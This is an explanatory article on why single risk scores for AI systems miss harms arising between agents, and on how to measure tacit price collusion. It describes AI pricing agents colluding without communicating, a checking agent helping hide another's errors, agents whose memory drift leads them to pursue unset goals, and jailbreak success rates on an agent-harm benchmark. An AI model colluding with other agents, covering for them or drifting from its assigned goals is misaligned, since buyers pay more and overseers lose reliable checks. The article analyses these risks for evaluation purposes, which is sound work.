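# Why single risk scores can miss harms that arise between AI agents, and how to measure those harms

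## What is a risk score, and which harms between agents are at issue?

A risk score is a single number or grade that summarizes what could go wrong with an AI system. Companies, security teams and evaluators use risk scores to decide which weakness to fix first, whether to release a product and how closely to monitor it afterwards. The common scores each describe one weakness, one test or one AI system, so they can miss some harms that arise from the combined actions of several AI systems in the same setting.

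Suppose three online shops sell the same kettle, which costs each shop £20 to supply. Each shop tells an AI agent to set prices that maximise profit, and tests the agent before release. All three agents pass because they refuse harmful requests, ignore instructions hidden in web pages and stay within their permissions. Once deployed, each agent reads the rivals' posted prices every few minutes and immediately matches any cut. A shop that lowers its price wins almost no extra customers and earns less on every sale, so after some weeks the agents stop cutting prices. The price settles at £28, about £6 more than buyers would pay under ordinary competition, even though no agent has messaged another or broken a rule.

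The shops are a made-up example, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from simulations and from German petrol stations that pricing algorithms may learn to collude even when their developers do not intend it.

### Agents, multi-agent systems and traces

An agent is an AI system, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with some independence. The word has no settled definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA distinguishes two properties that matter for risk. An agent's action-space is the range of things it may do, such as reading a database or making a payment. Its autonomy is how much it decides when and how to act without a person's approval. The kettle agents have a tiny action-space, since each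 can change only one number, but a lot of autonomy.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share resources or react to one another's actions. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. Two agents that run on the same language model can qualify, but a chain of planning and checking steps inside one participant does not. Some multi-agent systems have one owner, who arranges the agents in a line, under a supervising agent or as a loose group whose members pass tasks to one another. Others have no common owner, as in the kettle market, where the agents interact only through the prices they post.

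A trace is the full record of a run's messages, tool calls, memory changes and decisions. Some researchers start from traces when they study how faults spread, as in *HARP* (2026), a framework for measuring harm in multi-agent systems. A trace can only help with the interactions it covers. Each shop can keep a perfect record of its own agent and still lack the necessary evidence of how the three agents respond to one another over time.

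### Four common forms of risk score

The simplest form multiplies likelihood by severity. Risk managers already work with these two quantities, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, carry them over to agents using the vocabulary of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. A failure mode, in their terms, is a mechanism by which a system can fail; a risk adds how probable the failure is and how severe its consequences would be. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) contains a worked version for the protocols through which agents reach tools and each other. For every vulnerability, the analysts grade likelihood L and impact I as 1, 2 or 3 and compute

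R = L × I.

A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. The grades are ranks, not measured quantities, so the analysts use the product only to look up a category. A rare disaster (1 × 3) and a frequent nuisance (3 × 1) are both rated medium. Each score covers a single vulnerability. Companies that deploy agents apply the same thinking to a whole use case. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, Singapore's framework directs them to consider how an agent's autonomy and its access to sensitive data affect the likelihood and impact of a risk.

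Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. If a tester shows an agent 200 web pages with hidden instructions and the agent obeys 30 of them, the rate is 15%. Most of the people who report this rate are benchmark builders or red teams, testers who play the part of an attacker. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks for agent safety. One of them, AgentHarm (2025), measures the share of harmful multi-step tasks that an agent completes. GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the tasks without any attack on its safeguards and 73% with a standard jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat those safeguards. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are an example of the score, not an estimate of current risk.

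Security teams also use severity ratings such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. *SkillVetBench* (2026) explains that teams build these scores into repair tickets, service agreements and rules that hold back a release. CVSS was designed for flaws in code and has no dedicated metric for an instruction that hijacks a prompt, or for a danger that grows along a chain of agent skills.

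OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has therefore extended CVSS to agents in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March 2026. The extension adds ten amplification factors, among them autonomy, tool use, memory, opacity and multi-agent interaction. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol, shows an earlier version, 0.5, at work. The analysts grade each factor on a three-level scale, add the grades up and average the sum with the CVSS score. For one threat, the reuse of a valid payment mandate, they held the CVSS score at 8.9. Where a single agent could reuse the mandate, the AIVSS score was 6.3. Where the multi-agent factor applied as well, the ten factors summed to 5.0 and the score rose to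 6.7. (A plain average of 8.9 and 5.0 would be 6.95, so the full formula evidently lowers the result a little.)

Interaction between agents therefore changed the rating by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. OWASP's list of ten core risks includes cascading failures and multi-agent exploitation. But each score still rates a threat or vulnerability that somebody has identified, and the kettle agents have no flaw of that kind to rate.

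A composite index combines scores on several dimensions, usually as a weighted sum. Governance staff use it to sort a company's AI systems into tiers of oversight. In *CORTEX* (2025), one component of the index merges the severity of bias, gaps in explainability, drift in performance and exposure to security faults. A vulnerability that affects several of these gets a higher value than one confined to a narrow dimension (0.80 versus 0.50 in the paper's example).

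*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores each agent as a whole, and its starting formula is

R = (I × A) + Σ wₛnₛ,

where I is impact, A is autonomy, nₛ is the number of tools in severity class s and wₛ is the weight of that class. Read-only access to internal data has a weight of 0.5; an irreversible action such as a wire transfer has a weight of 5. An agent with 40 harmless internal queries would collect 20 points from its tools, and an agent that can execute trades and send money would collect 10. The paper identifies this defect itself and replaces the formula with one that caps the contribution of tools. Repairing the weights makes the ranking of agents more sensible. It does not change the fact that the index has one agent as its unit, with no term for what the agent's neighbours do.

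There is also no unified framework for combining agent-level figures into a system-level one, as Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*. They add that standard checks for toxicity and bias measure only the performance of individual agents.

### Two senses of emergent harm

An emergent harm is one that arises from interaction between agents and that tests of each agent alone do not reveal. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

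Writers on the subject use "emergent" in two senses, often side by side. Li and colleagues describe multi-agent dynamics that nobody can predict from single-agent safety evaluations, and a few lines later define emergent harmful behaviour as system-level behaviour that no individual agent's design intends. A harm can have either property without the other. A criminal can split a forbidden job into innocent-looking pieces and give each piece to a separate agent. Single-agent tests would miss the resulting harm, but the criminal intended it. Conversely, a recruitment model may disadvantage older applicants even though nobody involved wants it to, and an ordinary test of the model would show this.

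Some cases have both properties. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Neither seller wanted that price, and a test that held the competitor's price fixed would not have produced it.

Intention matters for blame and for law, but predictability matters more for measurement because it determines what has to be tested. How predictable a harm is also depends on the test. A trial with only one real agent might well expose the kettle agents if simulated rivals match every price cut.

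A harm can occur in a multi-agent system without being emergent. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of effect by what interaction between agents contributes. An inherited effect stays much the same when the connection between agents is removed. An amplified effect could occur without the connection but becomes more likely, wider or more lasting with it. A composition-induced effect appears only when the parts are combined. A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a property that has no meaning for one agent, such as the honesty of a vote. Collusion belongs to this last group because it requires at least two agents.

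### Collusion, bias amplification and outcome homogenisation

Collusion is coordination between agents that benefits them or their owners at the expense of others or of the system's purpose. It is explicit when the parties communicate to coordinate. In tacit collusion, each party reacts to what the others do without any agreement or explicit message, as the kettle agents do. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may be less clear for AI agents, which can communicate in forms unlike human ones and can coordinate because of a shared origin. They also use the term for some cases outside markets, where agents with the same goal cooperate in ways their overseers do not want. For example, an agent assigned to check another's work might instead help hide its errors.

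Bias amplification is a disparity between groups that is larger in a system's output than in its inputs or in any one agent's decisions. For example, four agents might screen job applicants in turn, with equally qualified applicants from group B passing each stage at 95% of the rate for group A. An audit of any single stage would find a gap of 5%, but group B's pass rate across all four stages would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of group A's, a gap of about 19%. Bias can also grow without selection, as when text becomes slightly more slanted each time another agent rewrites it.

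Outcome homogenisation occurs when many systems fail the same people more often than they would if their errors were independent. Say three employers each use a screening agent that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all three agents reject one good applicant in a thousand. If the agents run on the same model and err on the same people, all three can reject as many as one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases. Homogenisation happens because many products depend on a few underlying models, a dependence that Reid and colleagues discuss under the name of monoculture collapse. It fits the definition of emergent harm less well than the other two, because the agents need not interact, but it belongs with them because a score for one agent doesn't show it either.

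Researchers call such harms socio-technical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines a socio-technical system as one that combines people and technology in a particular structure to produce particular results, and argues that its effects have to be judged at the level of the whole. In the kettle case, a fourth shop that always undercuts the others could bring the price down even if the three agents stayed the same, and so could buyers who are content to wait. Institutions also matter, since existing competition law may not cover algorithms that coordinate without an agreement. In the hiring case, the damage depends on whether a rejected applicant has anywhere else to apply. Testing a model cannot reveal these conditions because they are not properties of the model.

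### The place of these harms in a wider taxonomy

The most widely framed map of the field is still that of Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025. It has two layers. The upper one contains three failure modes, which depend on the agents' objectives and on whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same objective fail to act together.
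- Conflict: agents with different but overlapping objectives fail to cooperate, and end up with an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for others.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete or to check each other.

Seven mechanisms, called risk factors, can cause these failures whatever the agents' exact incentives. Information asymmetries arise when some agents know things that others do not. Network effects let a small change in the agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group. Selection pressures are features of training and the market that favour undesirable behaviour. Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another. Commitment and trust covers the difficulty of making credible promises. Emergent agency refers to goals or capabilities that only the collective has. Multi-agent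 security covers attacks that become possible once there are many agents.

Price coordination fits the taxonomy well. Hammond and colleagues classify the German petrol case as collusion, with selection pressures and emergent agency as the factors behind it. Bias amplification and homogenisation appear under network effects, and compounding unfairness comes up again in a discussion of ethics. Neither has its own failure mode, because the taxonomy distinguishes failure modes by what the agents pursue, and a hiring chain can enlarge a disparity even when every agent pursues exactly the goal its owner set.

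## Why can a single score stay low while the harm is large?

A risk score can stay low, or a trust score high, while agents do serious harm together, for four reasons. An average over agents doesn't show whether they fail at the same time. A weighted sum lets strengths offset weaknesses. Some scores improve when agents coordinate, regardless of what the coordination achieves. And a test of one exchange can't detect harm that takes many exchanges to develop.

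### Averages and shared errors

Suppose a company has three agents that check documents, and an error reaches customers only if all three miss it. Each checker misses 5% of errors, so the average miss rate is 5%. If the checkers err independently, the probability that all three miss the same error is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

If the checkers are copies of one model and always miss the same errors, the probability that they all miss an error is 5%, which is 400 times the probability for independent checkers. Out of 100,000 errors, independent checkers let through about 12 and identical ones let through 5,000. Both teams have the same average, and they also match on every other figure an evaluator could compute by testing one checker at a time.

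Real checkers fall between these extremes. For two checkers with the same miss rate p,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.5, both checkers miss 2.6% of errors. Adding the second checker has roughly halved the number of errors that get through, whereas an independent second checker would have cut it by a factor of twenty.

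Current models have correlations of about this size. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with a known right choice. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives 7.4 for two judges with this correlation and an 8% error rate. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The models' majority vote was right 93% of the time, barely more often than a single judge.

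Five weaker open-weight models in the same experiment had a mean accuracy of 66% and an error correlation of only 0.20, so the more accurate models shared more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also reports that models from the same developer shared more errors. Hossain and colleagues saw almost no such difference among frontier models, where the correlation was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models, so buying checkers from different companies may not help much.

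An earlier panel shows how far the loss can go. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The usual way to express the loss is an effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the mean correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Some of those 51 are open to argument, because the "right" answer is the majority view of 100 human annotators who often disagreed among themselves. Difficult items are only a small part of the explanation, though. Kohli simulated judges that find the same items hard but otherwise vote independently, and their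 majority still reached about 94% accuracy, against 72% for the real panel.

Shared errors also affect risk scores, because evaluators often get these scores from panels of models. Hossain and colleagues used ten open-weight models as judges to compare good answers with bad ones. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in up to 28% of samples where a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

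These judges read the same items without interacting, and their individual accuracy was still almost no help in predicting how often they would fail together.

### Strengths that offset weaknesses

A composite index has a different fault, which appears even with one agent. A convenient example comes from Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of trust, risk and security management for systems of language-model agents. They propose to rate such a system on trustworthiness, explainability, user-centred performance and coordination, to put the four ratings on a common scale, and to combine them as

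M = Σ wᵢmᵢ,

where mᵢ is the rating in category i and wᵢ is its weight, which depends on the application. In healthcare, for example, trustworthiness and explainability might get more weight than efficiency.

If four categories each have a weight of 0.25, a system that scores 0.8 on all of them has a composite score of 0.8. So does a system that scores 0.5 on explainability, 0.8 on trustworthiness, 0.9 on user-centred performance and 1.0 on coordination, even though nobody can follow half of what it does. Raza and colleagues describe nearly the same case, warning that "a single number can mask specific weaknesses", and advise evaluators to publish the score for each category next to the total.

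Changing the weights changes how large a gain in one dimension must be to offset a low score in another, but gains can still offset low scores. If explainability has a weight of 0.4 and the other three dimensions 0.2 each, the lopsided system falls to 0.74. It could return to 0.8 through further gains elsewhere, if its other scores had room to rise. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises imbalance more than a plain average, but still gives the lopsided system 0.77. Only a rule such as "report the lowest score" prevents compensation altogether. That rule gives 0.5, but ignores the other three dimensions.

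Offsetting matters more for harms between agents when they are only one of many items in a score. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted dimensions, one of which measures harmful coordination. If the agents begin to collude and that dimension falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the index falls by only 0.08. A system that scored 0.85 now scores 0.77 and still passes a release threshold of 0.75. The multi-agent factor in OWASP's severity rating also has a small effect, 0.4 points out of ten, because it is one of ten factors in a sum.

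People accept this loss because one number is convenient. The OECD, which publishes its own composite indexes, finds them much easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators. It also concedes that users often misread them because it is hard to tell what went into the total.

### Scores that rise when agents collude

Publishing the score's breakdown does not help if the harm improves the component scores. This can happen because evaluators of multi-agent systems usually want agents to work well together, and collusion is one way of doing that.

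Raza and colleagues propose a Component Synergy Score for the coordination category. They describe it as a count or weighted count of effective interactions between agents, but give no formula. The score is higher when each agent's actions complement the others'. The category also includes the team's success rate and the number of messages the agents need to reach a decision, where fewer messages often mean more efficiency. Raza and colleagues intend these measures for agents that share a task, such as the planner, coder and tester in a software project.

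For trustworthiness, they offer the formula

T = (C + R + I) / S.

C is credibility, meaning the accuracy of the agent's outputs. R is reliability, or consistency over time. I is alignment and rapport with the user. S is self-orientation, which is high when an agent puts its own goals before its user's.

We can apply these measures to two of the kettle agents from the previous section, on a marketplace that rates the agents it hosts. Each agent reads prices accurately, behaves the same way every day and does exactly what its owner asked, so C, R and I are high. It has no goals apart from its owner's, so S is low. If C, R and I are each 0.9 and S is 0.3, T is 9. None of the four terms refers to the buyers, who pay £6 too much, so T would be the same for an agent that competed hard.

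The coordination measures may even favour collusion. When one agent holds its price, the other does too, and each action complements the other perfectly. Both owners reach their goal, and the agents exchange no messages at all. The owners' satisfaction rises as well, since the margin on a £20 kettle is £2 at the competitive price of £22 and £8 at £28. With invented but plausible scores, the composite index would move like this:

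| Dimension | Agents undercut each other | Agents hold the price at £28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Explainability | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| User-centred performance | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Coordination | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Composite, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.875 |

Explainability is unchanged because each agent can explain, clearly and truthfully, that it matched the lowest rival price because its owner wanted the highest profit. An evaluator who follows the advice to read the breakdown finds two scores unchanged and two improved.

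This example is an argument from definitions, and nobody has run it as an experiment. The review is a conceptual survey and doesn't test its metrics. The outcome depends largely on what an evaluator counts as an "effective" interaction. If an interaction were effective only when it left buyers no worse off, the Component Synergy Score would fall when the price rose. The review also suggests measuring trustworthiness with fairness indices and the frequency of rule violations. A marketplace with a rule against price coordination might record a violation if it could recognise coordination between agents that never communicate.

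Raza and colleagues list collusion among the risks of multi-agent systems, but they use the word mostly for something like groupthink, in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes. In one of their cases, the planning, coding and testing agents in ChatDev, a framework for writing software, all approved a faulty design because none had an outside standard to check it against. Here too, a risk score could be lower when the agents miss the fault than when they catch it. Three agents that agree at once produce a short, smooth conversation with a consistent shared plan, while a tester that found the fault would have caused disagreement, extra messages and a second round of work.

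Another weakness of the formula for T is that small changes in S, the denominator, can outweigh large changes in everything else. An agent with C at 0.5, R and I at 0.9, and S at 0.2 gets a T of 11.5. It outranks the agent with a T of 9, despite being far less accurate, because someone judged it slightly less self-interested. T also grows without limit as S approaches zero, so evaluators would have to rescale it before adding it to the composite index.

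### Harm that needs repetition

Most tests of agents consist of separate episodes. In *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, a paper on the software that surrounds a model, Gu (2026) observes that benchmarks still mostly report success in a single episode. The simplest problem is that small failure rates compound. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of them will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Gu also notes that on τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, agents that looked strong on a single attempt did far worse when they had to succeed on every one of several attempts.

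In principle, an evaluator who knows the single-attempt rate can calculate the compounded rate. Repetition is a bigger problem when it changes how agents behave, because then the compounded rate can't be calculated from a single episode.

Suppose an evaluator tests three agents that sell kettles, which cost them £20 each. Buyers want 90 kettles per round. If all three agents charge £28, they share the sales equally and each earns 30 × £8 = £240 per round. An agent that cuts its price to £27 takes all 90 sales and earns 90 × £7 = £630. If the test ends after that round, cutting is clearly the best move, and the evaluator records healthy competition.

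In a longer run, the rivals match the cut in the next round. Each agent then sells 30 kettles at £27 and earns £210, £30 less than before. The agent that cut its price gained £390 once and now loses £30 per round, so the gain is gone after 13 more rounds, which take about an hour at one round every few minutes. An agent that maximises profit over weeks therefore has a reason not to cut its price that doesn't exist in a one-round test. The evaluator could repeat the one-round test ten thousand times and still find no collusion.

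Harm can also build up in agents' memory. Raza and colleagues describe experiments in which agents kept adding to their own memory without validation. Over time, the agents' standing instructions drifted, and they began pursuing goals that nobody had set. Starting each test episode with a clean memory makes results comparable, but it also prevents the test from detecting this drift.

### The older critique of risk matrices

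Risk analysts debated single scores long before language-model agents existed. They mainly criticized the risk matrix, a table that converts grades for frequency and severity into a priority, like the 1-to-3 grading of agent protocols in the previous section.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe events tend to be rarer, its rankings can be worse than random.

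A small matrix illustrates this last result. Each hazard has a frequency and a severity between 0 and 1, and values above 0.5 count as high. The matrix rates a hazard's risk as low when both values are low, medium when one is high, and high when both are. Suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 then has frequency 0.15 and is rated medium, but its actual risk, frequency times severity, is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and is rated low, but its actual risk is 0.14. Every hazard rated medium here has a lower actual risk than every hazard rated low.

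*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) works through another of Cox's examples, which bears more directly on agents. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. A second leak spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top grade for frequency. But the severity of a one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating and the second a high one, even though the first loses more fuel. An overcharge of £6 on a kettle is the same sort of harm, because each instance is trivial but a million of them cost buyers £6 million.

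It is less clear how often such reversals happen in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) built a matrix for infections from blood transfusions in Canada, where frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 landed in the same low category, but the researchers got an outright reversal only after adding artificial data points that fitted the trend. They concluded that the flaw is real but of limited practical scope, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

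Cox's objections to risk matrices apply to a single hazard as much as to a group of agents. The problems arise from sorting probability and severity into a few grades, and an analyst with good estimates of both could avoid most of them by multiplying the estimates instead.

### The case for keeping one number

Someone still has to decide whether to release a system and which fault to fix first. Choosing between options means ranking them, and a manager who refuses to write down any weights will still apply some, but others won't be able to check them. Defenders of single scores can therefore argue that a bad score should be replaced with a better one.

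*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009), a later paper by the same critic, partly supports them. It considers organisations that score each possible safeguard and then buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. When the benefits of the safeguards are correlated, this procedure does not reduce risk as much as possible. Suppose a company can afford two of three checkers. A misses 5% of errors, B misses 6% and C misses 10%. A and B run on the same model, and B misses everything that A misses. C errs independently of both. Buying from the top of the list gives the company A and B, which together let through 5% of errors, while A and C together would let through 0.5%.

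Cox recommends choosing among whole portfolios of safeguards, for instance by their expected utility. Expected utility is also a single number, but here it applies to the whole set of safeguards rather than to each one separately.

The same change works for harms between agents. The probability that all three checkers miss an error is one number, and it is 400 times as high for identical checkers as for independent ones. For the kettle market, an evaluator could compute the total overcharge, which is £6 × 90 = £540 for every 90 kettles sold and zero under ordinary competition. All three agents can pass every individual test while this figure rises. Other single numbers computed on the group include the harm amplification ratio, which compares deviation across a whole run with deviation in the tampered agents, and several measures of systemic risk in finance.

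So the reply is right that a single number can register an emergent harm. But a number for the joint outcome can still miss the harm, because gains and losses can offset each other between people as well as between dimensions. In the overcharge example, if sales stay the same, buyers lose £540 and shops gain £540. An evaluator who adds up everyone's gains and losses gets zero and concludes that nothing has happened. To avoid this, the evaluator has to decide that buyers' losses count separately, which is a judgement about who deserves protection.

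A single measure of dependence can also fall while a group's decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers in a set of 2,000 pairs so that a subgroup of judges with a shared bias would be wrong together. As they raised the share of altered pairs to 20%, the correlation across all ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel appeared more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. The experiment was artificial and does not show how often this happens naturally, but it does show that two groups of agents can differ in which members fail together, and that one overall correlation can hide the difference.

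Whether a company can compute a score for a joint outcome depends on whose data it needs. For a joint miss rate, the company needs only data from its own three checkers. For the overcharge, it would need the sales of rival shops and a defensible estimate of the competitive price. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have: one organisation in charge of all of them, several organisations under agreed rules, or an open environment with no central authority. They warn that failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. The same limit applies to scoring the joint outcome, because in an open market there may be no participant with all the data.

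A single score can miss a harm because it combines too much into one number or because it measures the wrong thing. To tell which, we can check whether seeing every agent's score on every dimension would reveal the harm, and whether a single score for the agents' joint outcome would.

| Source of the problem | Complete breakdown by agent | One number for the joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | No: every checker still shows 5% | Yes: 5% instead of 0.0125% |
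| Strengths offset weaknesses | Yes | Not if some people's gains cancel others' losses |
| Coordination raises the score | No: no dimension gets worse | Yes, if it counts losses to outsiders |
| Harm needs repetition | No, if each test lasts one round | Yes, if the run is long enough |

Of these four problems, only offsetting comes mainly from using a single number, and the coarse grades of a risk matrix belong in the same category. The other three come from what the evaluator chooses to examine. An evaluator who looks at only one agent will miss errors that agents share, one who considers only the owner's interests will miss the buyers' loss, and one who looks at a single round will miss harms that take weeks to develop. A company that replaces its composite index with separate scores for each agent therefore fixes offsetting but not the other three problems.

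## How can collusion between agents be measured?

Price collusion is easier to measure than other kinds of collusion because economists already had a theory of how cartels hold together. They use one number to measure how far sellers' profits exceed the competitive level, and a separate test to see how sellers react when one of them cuts its price. Outside markets, the measures are less settled and depend more on what the evaluator can observe.

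### The profit index

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing algorithms compete in simulated markets and placed their profits on a scale from competition to monopoly:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what the sellers earn when each sets the price that maximizes its own profit in a single round, given the others' prices (the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game). Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all the prices. If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit 150 and observed profit 135, then Δ = (135 − 100)/(150 − 100) = 0.7, so the sellers have captured 70% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. The index is 0 at competitive profit, 1 at monopoly profit, and negative when sellers earn less than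 competitive profit.

Only the observed profit comes from records. The other two are estimates, and the index is sensitive to errors in them. If competitive profit in the example were really 120, Δ would be 0.5, and at 130 it would be 0.25.

In a simulation the evaluator writes the rules of demand and can solve for both benchmarks. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, sets out the calculation for a market that several of these experiments share. Two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit, and every buyer picks one of the two products or buys nothing. If both charge the same price and each attracts a share s of the buyers, then

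competitive price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

monopoly price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 2s),

where 0.25 reflects how different the two products seem to buyers. A competing seller that raises its price loses some buyers to its rival and others altogether. A monopolist loses only the second group, because it owns the rival too, so it can charge more. The share s itself depends on the price, so the evaluator solves each equation numerically and gets 1.473 for competition and 1.925 for monopoly.

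In a real market, an evaluator isn't given the demand function. For the kettle shops in the earlier sections, they would have to estimate from sales data how buyers respond to different prices. If the agents have held the price at £28 for months, the data contain few other prices to learn from.

Some researchers, including Garra, use prices instead of profits in the formula, which gives different values. If both sellers in the simulated market charge a price halfway between the benchmarks, the price version is 0.5 but the profit version is 0.71, because profit rises quickly at first and flattens out near the monopoly price. Readers therefore need to check which version each study uses before comparing values.

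### Why a high index is not proof

Sellers can also earn high profits by accident. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which learning algorithms chose how much to produce and settled on less than they would have under competition, which kept prices high. In some runs, the algorithms had no memory of past actions and gave no weight to future profit. They could not have punished a rival for producing more, and the threat of punishment would not have affected their choices, yet they restricted output even more than the other algorithms did. More likely, they had failed to learn their own best strategy. Pricing software can make a similar mistake if it ignores competitors when it estimates demand, because it then misjudges how many customers the seller would lose by raising its price.

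Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't.

The buyer of a £28 kettle loses £6 whether the sellers are colluding or overcharging by mistake, so the index is enough for an evaluator who wants only the size of the harm. The cause matters because it affects whether a seller's owner has a reason to replace the software. Overcharging by mistake reduces the seller's profit, while a working cartel earns it more than competing would. Researchers also differ on how to define collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broad definition, which requires only that learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to.

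### Forcing one agent to cut its price

An evaluator can test whether punishment keeps a price up by making one agent cut its price and watching how the others respond. Suppose the three kettle agents have settled at £28, each selling 30 kettles per round and earning £240. The evaluator overrides agent A for one round and sets its price at £26. A sells all 90 kettles and earns £540, which is £300 more than before. From the next round on, every agent chooses its own price again.

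If the price falls to £24 for two rounds, then rises to £26, £27 and back to £28, agent A earns £120, £120, £180 and £210 in the four rounds before the price fully recovers. That is £330 less than it would have earned at a steady £28. Even counting what A gained from its price cut, it ends up £30 worse off, so an agent that looks a few rounds ahead would not cut its price.

If the rivals instead stay at £28 and A could profit repeatedly from the same cut, this suggests that no threat is holding the price up and A has simply missed a profitable opportunity. If all three prices fall to about £22 and stay there, the cut appears to have restarted competition. A drop in the rivals' prices is weak evidence of collusion by itself because ordinary competitors also respond to a cheaper rival. The return to £28 is harder to explain without collusion, since sellers that each chose their best price for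 the current round would not raise their prices back to that level.

The evaluator should also rerun the same rounds without the forced price cut, to check whether prices would have moved anyway. The evaluator can do this by saving the state of the simulation and restarting from it as often as necessary.

The test needs less information than the index. It requires controlling one seller and seeing the others' prices, but not knowing the demand function or a competitive benchmark. A single shop could even try it in a live market, but it couldn't replay the same week without the price cut, so a change in wholesale costs might look like a punishment or the end of one. The test can also miss collusion if the agents ignore a single unusual price, so one negative result doesn't rule collusion out.

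Calvano and colleagues found collusion among sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation and updates one entry after every round. The algorithms could not communicate and knew nothing about the market at the start. In most cases they settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive one. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to the earlier price. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but remained substantial with three or four.

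The main doubt about this result was that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although their prices began to rise much earlier. A shop that changes its price every few minutes would take years to complete that many rounds.

### Language-model sellers and their instructions

Language models do not need this training because they already have general knowledge about prices and competition. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and wrote a short plan for its next turn. It could not send messages, and nobody told it that its competitor was also a machine.

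The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs for each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first, which I call the profit prompt, also told it not to do anything to undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt encouraged risky or aggressive exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more.

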